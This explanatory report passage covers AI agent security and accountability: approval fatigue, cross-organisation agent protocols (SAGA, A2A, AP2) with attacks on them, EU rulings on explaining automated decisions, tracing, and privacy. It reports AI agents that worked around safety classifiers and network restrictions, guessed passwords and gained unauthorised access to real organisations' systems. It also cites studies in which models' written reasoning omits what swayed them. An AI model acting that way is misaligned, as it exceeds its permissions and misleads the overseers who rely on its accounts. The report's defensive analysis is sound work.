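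Evidence from AI agents also supports this, though mostly indirectly. Invariant Labs noted that many Claude Desktop users choose "Always Allow". Claude for Chrome offers an "Act without asking" mode for people who don't want to be interrupted. Heaton reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used auto mode by default since mid-August 2026, which replaces the question to the user with an automatic check. These examples show that many people would rather not get approval requests and that product designers have responded, but they don't measure how carefully people read the requests.

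Replacing approvals with a classifier may well improve security for routine actions. A classifier examines the ten-thousandth request the same way as the first, and in the browser test auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5 without human help. But a person knows what they asked for, while the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. In the forged-click case, only the person could know that nobody had clicked.

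It makes sense, then, for an agent to ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient or sending files outside the company. A user who is asked twice a week is more likely to think before answering. The rules for which actions need approval should be written in ordinary code, because a model manipulated by a prompt injection might classify its own action as routine.

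Heaton adds that when a company changes a default, people who chose careful settings months earlier may find their software working differently, even though they didn't choose the change. An administrator who approved a tool because it required confirmation before acting would need to review that approval after such a change.

### Unintended actions without an attacker

Defences against injection address only the danger from someone else's text, but an agent can also do something its user never wanted while trying to finish a task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, with no attacker involved. Often, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

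Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that it occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to get into a service without permission. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out. These attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that they were made to complete the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal. A rate this low can still produce many incidents. At exactly 0.01%, ten million outputs would include 1,000 of them.

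The consequences can also reach outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, test environments run by other companies. Anthropic found the incidents while reviewing old records, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment.

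In such cases, there are no injected instructions for a scanner to detect. Training an agent to distrust web pages does not teach it to stop when a login fails. The check on outgoing actions could help, since it examines what the agent is about to do, regardless of who suggested it. Site permissions could also help if the code that enforces them runs where the agent cannot change it.

After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a blunt, deterministic control that works whether the problem comes from an attacker, a misunderstanding or an overeager agent. A company can accept somewhat less realistic tests, but a browser agent needs internet access to be useful.

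## SAGA, A2A and AP2: agents that act for users across organisations

Claude for Chrome could not tell a user's click from one that another extension had forged. An agent that receives a request from another company's agent faces a harder version of this problem. Inside one company, an administrator can look up any account and shut it down, but two companies do not control each other's accounts, software or logs. The receiving company needs to know whose agent sent the request, what that person has allowed it to do, and who is liable if it causes a loss.

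Three recent designs cover different parts of how agents act for users across organisations. SAGA, a research architecture, establishes whose agent is calling and limits how often it may call. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a common format for exchanging work and leaves most checks to the companies that use it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties a purchase to limits the user has approved. None of them determines who is liable, although AP2 produces evidence for a dispute.

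### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose Lena asks an agent to move a hotel booking by one day. With impersonation, the agent acts as Lena, using her password or a session she has already opened. It can then do anything Lena can, such as cancelling her other bookings. The hotel's log records every action under her name, so if she later disputes a change, the hotel can't tell from the log whether she or the agent made it.

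With delegation, the agent has its own identity and a limited grant from Lena, such as permission to move this one booking before Friday. The hotel can check the grant and record both Lena's name and the agent's. OAuth tokens, which MCP uses, already provide limited grants, but agents whose owners have never dealt with each other also need a way to check each other's identity.

### How SAGA connects two agents

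*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses a central service, the Provider, to keep a register of users and agents. Suppose Lena's calendar agent is trying to arrange a meeting with Omar, who works at another company and has his own calendar agent.

Omar first registers as a user. An outside identity service confirms that he is a real person, and a certificate authority links his email address to a public key, which others can use to check his signatures. He then registers his agent by signing a record of its name, device, network address and keys. The Provider checks this record and also signs it. Agents cannot register themselves or other agents.

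Omar also uploads a batch of one-time keys and writes a contact policy, which sets how many of these keys each caller may receive:

```
lena@north.example:calendar_agent    15
*@north.example:calendar_agent       10
*@north.example:*                    25
```

The most specific matching rule applies, so Lena's calendar agent gets 15 keys and her colleagues' calendar agents get ten each. A caller that matches no rule gets no keys, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

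The agents then make contact in four steps:

1. Lena's agent asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the policy, hands over one key with the address of Omar's agent, and reduces the remaining budget from 15 to 14.
2. Lena's agent checks Omar's signatures and connects to his agent directly. Omar's agent checks that the Provider has registered Lena's.
3. The two agents compute a shared secret. If x is the secret half of Omar's one-time key and y is the secret half of a long-term key belonging to Lena's agent, they exchange only the public halves, gˣ and gʸ. Each side can then compute (gʸ)ˣ = (gˣ)ʸ, using arithmetic that makes it impractical for an eavesdropper to do the same.
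4. Omar's agent uses this secret to encrypt an access token, which Lena's agent attaches to each request. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.

The Provider takes no part in the conversation that follows. If each token allows ten requests, Lena's agent can make at most 15 × 10 = 150 requests before Omar has to renew its budget. At any time, he can also block it from getting more keys.

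SAGA binds the token to the public key of Lena's agent, a protection that the tokens stolen from Drift lacked. A thief who takes both the token and the agent's private keys can still act as that agent until the token runs out or someone blocks it.

SAGA limits how much agents can communicate more than what they can communicate about. Syros and colleagues describe each token as scoped to a task, and the agents discard it when the task ends, but the contents they list for the token do not include permitted actions. Lena's agent could therefore use its requests to propose a meeting time or to ask about everything else in Omar's week, and Omar's agent would still have to decide what to answer.

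### SAGA's security tests and overhead

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with eight kinds of hostile agent. SAGA blocked seven, including agents that presented an expired token, used another agent's token or identity, or tried to register copies of themselves. The eighth had a valid token and got through until it reached the token's limits.

Syros and colleagues presented the final version at the NDSS security conference in 2026. It adds formal proofs, produced with two automated verification tools, that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their messages secret from an attacker who can intercept and forge network traffic. The researchers state that defending against prompt injection is not a goal. If a malicious web page hijacks Lena's agent, the agent becomes the eighth kind of attacker, and Omar's agent receives an authenticated message that Lena never wanted to send.

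The time SAGA adds depends mostly on how often an agent has to return to the Provider. For m requests with a limit of Q requests per token, it is:

(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉

The cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds per visit. If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds and each token covers ten requests, then 100 requests need ten visits, which add about 1.6 seconds in total. With one request per token, they would add nearly 16 seconds. Larger limits save time but let a hijacked agent make more requests before it needs a new token.

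In the 2025 tests, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to an expense-report task that took about 28 seconds, or 0.6%. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested SAGA with newer models and a more widely distributed Provider. There, it added 0.32 seconds to a calendar task that took about nine seconds, or 3.6%. Faster models raise the percentage because they shorten the task, but a third of a second is still a small delay in return for these checks.

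### A compromised Provider

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the rules. Laws and colleagues, two of whom also designed SAGA, carried out 16 attacks using a Provider that broke them. A compromised Provider can skip the identity check, which lets in agents that nobody can trace to a person. It can also falsely confirm that it has revoked an agent, hand out extra one-time keys, or copy users' login details. Like Drift's token store, the Provider concentrates many organisations' risk in one place.

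Omar's signature limits this damage, because the Provider cannot change his agent's address without invalidating the signature. But in the 2025 implementation, the Provider also ran the certificate authority. An attacker who controlled both could probably certify a false key for Omar and use it to sign a false record.

Laws and colleagues' most secure remedy runs several copies of the Provider and requires them to agree on each operation. It needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f malicious ones, so four copies can tolerate one. This prevents the attacks on integrity and availability, but it cuts the system's capacity for the most common requests to about 1% of what it was. The researchers suggest reserving it for agents with access to very sensitive data.

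Detecting misbehaviour is much cheaper. A monitor that compares incoming requests with changes in the database kept about 95% of SAGA's capacity and caught every attack in the test after a short delay. Alternatively, users can audit the Provider by making requests whose correct result they already know, such as trying to contact an agent they have just revoked. This kept about 85% of capacity. If an audit makes m checks every δ seconds, the Provider cheats on a share α of requests, and each check on a cheating Provider succeeds, the expected time to detection is:

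δ / (1 − (1 − α)ᵐ)

With four checks every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats 30% of the time is caught after about 20 seconds on average, and one that cheats 1% of the time is caught after more than six minutes.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. A Provider that targeted only one company could behave correctly towards all the others, so their audits would find nothing and the targeted company would have to run its own. None of the remedies stops a compromised Provider from copying private data.

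### Exchanging tasks through A2A

Google launched A2A in April 2025. The first stable version followed in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). More than 150 organisations support the protocol. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses it to pass long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps.

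An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured document that lists its skills, its network addresses and the login it requires. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to get a price for moving 40 pallets. The agent reads a haulage company's card and sends a message to that company's agent. The haulier's agent can reply at once or create a task with an identifier, which the manufacturer's agent uses to follow progress. The quote comes back as an "artifact", A2A's term for a task's output.

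The A2A specification calls its approach "opaque execution", meaning that agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The haulier can therefore give a quote without revealing its pricing method or customer database, and a hijacked agent at the manufacturer cannot access either directly. But the manufacturer cannot see whether the haulier's agent passed the shipment details to a subcontractor. A system like FIDES could no longer track the data at this point unless the haulier preserved the system's labels.

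A client also has no standard way to confirm that an agent can do what its card advertises, because a skill consists of a name, tags and examples (Ghumare, 2026). Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* recounts two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes the address, so the client sends its work to the attacker. In context poisoning, which is A2A's version of tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions.

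The current version specifies how to sign a card and check the signature. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that both steps are optional. Checking a signature stops shadowing if the client knows whose key to expect. It does not stop a card's own publisher from poisoning the context, because the publisher can sign malicious text.

A February 2026 draft submitted to the IETF criticises A2A for lacking cryptographic identity checks and for revealing all of an agent's abilities to anyone who fetches its card. A2A version 1.0 partly addresses this with card signatures and an optional extended card that only logged-in callers receive. A card can also list the permissions each skill needs, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). A company can use these features to restrict callers, but A2A has no equivalent of SAGA's contact policy, which a third party enforces before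 two agents can talk.

### One purchase with a price limit

AP2 covers purchases and is available as an extension to A2A. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported its launch. The original design had separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the companies handling the money what the agent may pay.

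Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed one covers a single purchase. If the user is present, they approve closed mandates directly. Otherwise, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed mandates within the limits of the open ones.

Suppose Lena wants a particular coffee grinder from a named shop if the price falls to $80 or less by Friday:

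1. Her shopping agent drafts two open mandates containing the model, the shop, the price limit, the deadline and the agent's public key. Lena reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls.
2. On Thursday, the price drops to $74. The shop signs a checkout for one grinder at that price and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, which would change if anyone altered the checkout.
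4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks that $74 and the payee are within Lena's limits. It then releases a payment credential for this checkout.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate and requests payment. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. Both issue signed receipts.

Attempts to change the purchase would have these results:

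| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent signs a payment of $740 | The credential provider refuses because the limit is $80 |
| The agent signs a payment to another seller | The credential provider refuses because Lena named one shop |
| An outsider changes the payee on a signed mandate | The signature check fails |
| An outsider swaps in a $79 checkout after the agent has signed | The shop refuses because the hash differs, although $79 is within the limit |
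| A fake notice persuades the agent to buy at $79 instead of waiting for an announced sale | Every check passes |

If the shop itself swapped the checkout, its own check would be worthless, and Lena would depend on the payment processor's check.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to perform every check, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of the sale. But it relies on the agent to obey one rule, which is meant to stop it from using the same open mandate for several purchases. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the protection is much stronger if the credential provider also records which open mandates it has accepted.

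### What a valid signature leaves open

The checks show that the purchase fits the mandate, but the shopping agent wrote the mandate. If a malicious page misled the agent before Lena signed, the draft might contain an $800 limit or the attacker's shop. Lena would have to notice this on the trusted surface, and approval fatigue could again make her miss it. If she missed it and signed, her signature would be valid evidence that she authorised a purchase she did not want.

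After Lena signs, an attacker can only do what her limits allow, but those limits may be wide. If she asks for "a good grinder under $80" from any seller, an attacker can open a shop, sign a genuine checkout for a worthless grinder at $79 and persuade the agent to choose it. Lena can prevent this by naming the model and the shop, but she then loses much of the benefit of having an agent compare shops.

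Information-flow control could help with the first danger. A rule like the one in FIDES could accept a price limit or payee in the draft only if it came from Lena's request. Such a rule would be less useful for the open-ended purchase, where Lena wants the agent to choose a seller based on what it reads.

Lena does not always sign the mandate herself. AP2 also lets those checking a mandate rely on a list of trusted agent providers, in which case the evidence of her approval depends on trusting the company that supplies the agent.

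In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user and each company saw. These records would help Lena if the agent had paid $740, because someone must have skipped a check. They would help her less with the worthless grinder, since they would show a purchase within her limits. AP2 does not cover how disputes are handled, so whether Lena, the seller or the agent's supplier bears the loss depends on their contracts and the law.

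### Chains of delegation

An agent may also pass work to another agent, which passes part of it to a third. Suppose Lena's agent has permission to spend $500 on a trip and asks a travel company's agent to arrange it. That agent then asks an airline's agent for a ticket. Each grant of permission should allow no more than the one before it. To check this, the airline would need to see Lena's original limit, or at least trustworthy evidence of it.

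SAGA does not supply this evidence. The airline's agent could learn from SAGA's token that the travel company's agent is calling, but not that Lena started the task. AP2's mandates could in principle pass from one shopping agent to another, but this is outside the specification's current scope.

A2A partly solves this problem. Ghumare describes how an agent that needs approval can pause its task and send the client an explanation. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The pause grants no permission, and approval for one interruption does not cover later messages. Credentials should be sent outside the chain, because every agent in it could read them. But the explanation passes through those agents, and a hijacked one could reword it before Lena reads it.

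### Central registries and open discovery

SAGA's central register lets users block a caller or shut down an agent in one place, and it stops unauthorised callers before they learn how to reach their target. But the Provider that runs the register learns who wants to contact whom. Syros and colleagues estimate that a register split into seven parts could support about 270 million agents. Agreeing on who should run it may be harder than scaling it, especially for companies that compete with one another. Several Providers could share the work, but nobody has yet designed the protocols for this.

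With A2A, a company can publish an agent card at a standard address on its own website without anyone's permission. A client that fetches the card learns which domain it came from and must decide whether to trust that domain's owner. Agents can make contact without a central service's approval, but no such service can cut off a malicious agent for everyone.

Companies can also use a curated catalogue of cards. A2A describes this option but leaves registration to whoever runs the catalogue. AGNTCY, an open-source project, spreads its directory across many computers instead. Laws and colleagues point out that its design does not account for some of these computers being compromised, so users still have to trust the computers that host the directory.

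Open discovery has had little real-world testing. In July 2026, Lumar's *A2A agent card* described cards as standard inside large companies' agent platforms but rare on the open web, where Lumar could not verify any public card publisher. A system can also combine A2A with SAGA, since SAGA can carry A2A messages and protect A2A cards with its own signatures.

### Standards work on agent identity

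The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage in its work on agent identity. In February 2026, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST is using the draft to ask companies and government bodies how they should identify agents, authenticate them and control what they do. Later that month, NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which IDMWORKS says covers industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent identity.

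The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a November 2026 conference talk, still described the demonstration project as planned. The IETF draft on Agent Cards is also only a proposal, made as an individual submission.

NIST's project, which has not yet begun, may not produce a new protocol, because the centre responsible for it builds reference designs from existing standards and commercial products. The centre could show companies how to combine those products, but the protocols' maintainers would still have to fill gaps such as AP2's missing rules for delegation between agents.

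## The Dun and Bradstreet ruling: explaining a decision made across several systems

AP2's signed mandates help a user who authorised a purchase and later disputes it. But agents can also make decisions about people who never used one, as when a lender's agent turns down a loan applicant. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, one company had refused a customer because of another company's automated output. The case predates most agents, but many agent decisions will work the same way.

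### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to tell CK about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

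D&B had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna Administrative Court, this information indicated that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month. Another Austrian court had found in October 2019 that D&B had infringed the GDPR. D&B disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that D&B had done enough.

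CK challenged this, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

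### An explanation the person can use

The CJEU held that CK can require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data D&B used. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain a decision.

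The standard follows from the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for the decision. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In a counterfactual explanation like this, a lender might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments in the past two years.

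Counterfactuals are short and practical, but they can be selective. If an applicant missed a payment and also moved house, the lender could truthfully mention only the payment, even if the applicant had better grounds to object to the lender's use of the move. National courts will have to decide when such an explanation leaves out too much.

The words "actually applied" also matter, because an explanation can be clear and concise but describe a different calculation from the one used. The CJEU held that D&B must explain any difference between the real assessment and the result it reported to CK.

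### Trade secrets go to a judge

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law can't fix the result of this weighing in advance.

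The company therefore can't be the only judge of its own secrecy claim. But it can hand over only the records it has kept, and providing a complete record is harder when several companies each hold part of it.

### Who explains a score that another company bought

The CJEU had considered a decision split between companies in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. If so, an applicant could be left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would owe none because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it.

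The Court closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The ruling has a larger consequence than the duty to explain, because the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

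Agents make the "draws strongly" test harder to apply. An agent may combine a score with an application, bank records and a fraud warning, and follow the score less predictably than a bank with a fixed cut-off. The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If the agent refuses 960 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the scoring company has almost certainly made a decision about them. If it refuses 550, the company could argue that it only supplied one input. The lender would still have to explain its own automated refusal but might be unable to explain the score, so part of the old gap would return. Calculating these rates requires records of many applications.

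### Article 86 and the AI Act's dates

The GDPR rules in both cases cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions a person makes using AI output, as agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The article applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

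Article 86 gives this right only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most for refusals that a loan officer signs. It places the duty to explain on the lender, not on the company that calculated the score. The credit entry in Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so under Article 86 a lender could have to explain the credit score's role in a refusal but not the fraud checker's.

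In July 2026, the EU changed the Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the general application date remained 2 August 2026. But National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems.

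The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. The text seems to me to slightly favor the plain reading, because Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III.

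The postponed sections also contain the Act's logging duties, which require high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. On a plain reading, the duty to explain came into effect 16 months before the duty to keep the records needed to explain a decision.

### A loan refusal in five calls

Suppose Nora applies for a loan. The lender's agent reads her application, calls a scoring service and a fraud checker run by two other companies, and refuses. A trace, the linked record of the calls made while the systems handle one request, might look like this:

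| Time | Caller | Tool | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Lender's agent | Read application | Application number | Income €2,600 a month; moved in March |
| 10:02:13 | Lender's agent | Get credit score | Name, birth date, address | 612 out of 1,000 |
| 10:02:14 | Scoring service | Search debt register | Name, birth date | One late payment |
| 10:02:16 | Lender's agent | Check for fraud | Name, address | Warning: recent move |
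| 10:02:21 | Lender's agent | Save decision | Application number, "refuse" | Saved |

This already lets Nora see where the error entered if the debt register has confused her with someone else. It would also let an investigator see if the agent had read a planted document between the fraud check and the refusal.

The trace doesn't show why the agent refused. The score might have been too low even without the fraud warning, or the warning might have led the agent to refuse a borderline case. Nora's move might also have counted twice, because both companies received her address and the scoring service may have used it. Neither company could detect this from its own records. The lender could suspect it, but couldn't confirm it without knowing how the scoring service uses addresses.

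### How one trace crosses company boundaries

Each company normally records its own calls, so somebody has to match the records later. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a common identifier for this. W3C designed it for web requests passing between services, and the July 2026 version of MCP sets out how to carry it in a tool call. The lender's agent adds a field such as this one, which is the example in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026):

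```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
    "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The opening digits give the format's version, the long middle part identifies the whole trace, the shorter part after it identifies the step that made the call, and the last two digits indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. When the scoring service searches the debt register, it passes on the same trace identifier with a new step identifier. Software that receives all the records can arrange them as a tree, with the debt search under the scoring call and the scoring call under the agent's task.

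Several Model Context Protocol (MCP) libraries already did this before 2026. The maintainers wrote it into the specification so that everyone would use the same field names. If one developer called the field "traceparent" and another added MCP's prefix, the link between their records would break, according to the proposal behind the change. The maintainers list the change among the version's minor ones.

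MCP covers only the identifiers. For the records, its new version deprecates its own logging feature and points developers to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports what it is doing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common names for the fields in a record, including the model that responded, its settings, the tool and any error. With these names, an investigator can search records from different products in the same way. The conventions were still under development in April 2026, and the MCP fields have since moved to a separate OpenTelemetry repository.

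A default OpenTelemetry record of Nora's application would contain much less than the table. Tool inputs and results are optional fields, and under the conventions developers should leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs unless a user chooses to record them. The lender would have a record of the agent's call to the scoring service at 10:02:13, but no record of the score, 612.

OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool's description when the tool runs, but advises against recording the full list of available tools by default. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, the malicious tool's description caused the leak without the tool ever running. A default record could therefore omit that description.

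Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to reveal a slow service, but if a lender keeps 10% of its traces, nine out of ten refused applicants have no trace. OpenTelemetry allows a separate function to save a call's contents whether or not the trace is in the sample, and a lender could use this for every refusal.

### A shared format does not make anyone share

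MCP requires trace fields to follow the W3C format only "when present", so a scoring company can comply by leaving them out. It can also comply by attaching the lender's identifier to excellent records that it never shows anyone. A shared trace format makes records easier to combine once someone has obtained them through a contract, a regulator or a court.

A common identifier is still useful. If a court orders both companies to produce their records of Nora's application, it can use the identifier to match the records within minutes. Without one, the court would have to compare names and times, which is error-prone when a scoring service handles thousands of requests a minute.

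A trace identifier is weak evidence of who did what, though, because any caller can write any value into the field. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that the client and server names in MCP messages are self-reported and unsuitable for security decisions. In a log meant as evidence, the caller's identity should therefore come from a verified access token.

Companies often lack even their own part of the record. The NSA attributes the poor or missing logs in many MCP deployments to the specification, which leaves audit requirements to developers. Its guidance gives no count, so it's hard to tell how common poor logging is among companies that make important decisions about people. The NSA recommends recording every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible.

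A hash lets a company prove later that a result is the one it originally received, without keeping a readable copy in the log. But it hides a credit score poorly, because there are only about a thousand possible scores and anyone with the log can hash each one to see which matches. To prevent this, the lender would have to add a secret key to the calculation and store that key outside the log.

### Asking the model for its reasons

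The lender could try to fill the gap in the trace by asking the agent why it refused Nora, or by saving the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Either would probably produce a short, readable account of the kind the CJEU seems to want, but that account might not describe what caused the decision.

Researchers can test this by changing the prompt and, if the answer changes, checking whether the written reasoning mentions what was changed. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

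In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

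Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfect in one study and unreliable in the other because the studies measured different things. In the first, the model very rarely gave contradictory answers to simple comparisons. In the second, when something in the prompt swayed the model, its reasoning usually didn't mention it. The second result matters more for Nora, because if her name or postcode influenced the refusal, the written reasoning might discuss only her income.

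A model's later explanation of what it did can be wrong even for a trivial task. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

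These experiments were all done in 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current agent. The method still applies, and I would want a lender to run it on its own agent before relying on the agent's stated reasons.

An attacker can also shape the account directly, as happened to Copilot's list of sources in EchoLeak. Written reasoning can still suggest which inputs to investigate, but using it as the explanation risks repeating D&B's mistake of giving CK a readable account that didn't match the real assessment.

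### Running the decision again

A lender can get better evidence by repeating the decision with one input changed. It feeds the model the saved application and tool results, so that it doesn't query the scoring service again, and counts the refusals. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one repetition isn't enough. With invented numbers for Nora's case:

| Input to the model | Refusals in 100 runs |
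|---|---|
| As recorded | 96 |
| Score raised from 612 to 680 | 15 |
| Fraud warning removed | 91 |
| Both changes | 3 |

Here the score mattered far more than the warning. The lender can tell Nora this without knowing how the model works or trusting its stated reasons. The lender can also use the same test to check whether replacing her name or postcode changes the result.

This comes close to the counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested, but the lender can give only part of it. Nora can't change her score directly, so she needs to know what changes to her data would have raised it to 680, and only the scoring company can work that out. Under the SCHUFA ruling, she can ask the company, provided the lender draws strongly on the score.

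Repeating a decision requires the exact text the model received, the tool descriptions and results, the settings and the same version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the lender can no longer run the test. It would be safer to run the test at the time of each refusal and save the results. A few dozen extra model calls should be affordable for a loan, though perhaps not for a €10 phone contract.

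### Full logs and privacy

The detail that makes a log useful for explaining decisions also makes it dangerous to keep. Nora's full trace contains her income, address and debts, copied from three companies into one place. The Drift thieves searched stolen support cases for passwords and keys, and a log of exact tool inputs could contain both. Companies must also reconcile such logs with the GDPR's duty of data minimisation.

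The trace identifier itself creates a smaller risk, because it lets several companies link their records about one person. The Model Context Protocol proposal notes that trace fields may contain such identifiers and leaves implementers to decide how to handle them.

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. It works well for passwords and account numbers, which an explanation rarely needs, but less well for the facts behind the decision. If the lender deletes Nora's address, nobody can later check whether her move counted twice. Storing "moved within the past year" instead of the two addresses would preserve the relevant fact and reveal much less, but somebody has to guess in advance which facts will matter.

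Keeping records for less time reduces how many a thief can take at once. A lender that handles 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000 would hold 300,000 full records at any time if it kept them all for three years. If it kept refusals for three years but approvals for only three months, it would hold 80,000, made up of 60,000 refusals and 20,000 approvals. Checks for discrimination also need information about approvals, but anonymous statistics may be enough for many of these checks.

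Keeping records for three years may not be enough to cover a dispute. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's 2019 decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, after which the case still had to return to Vienna. When someone makes an access request or complaint, the company should therefore stop automatically deleting their records. The applicant in the SCHUFA case had asked for both information and erasure, and SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score. A company that receives both requests should answer the request for information first, because it can't explain data it no longer has.

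Separate access seems to me the most useful of these remedies. OpenTelemetry recommends it for live systems that handle sensitive data. The trace contains only a reference to the contents, which are kept in another store with its own access rules. Engineers can then see that the scoring call took two seconds without seeing Nora's score. A small complaints team can open the contents, and the lender can log each access.

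This arrangement also suits the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Nora receives a short explanation, while the authority or court can examine the full record, including any trade secrets and other people's data. However, the contents store remains a valuable target, and if an agent had permission to read it, a prompt injection could again reach all those applications.

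## Protection by design in law and official guidance

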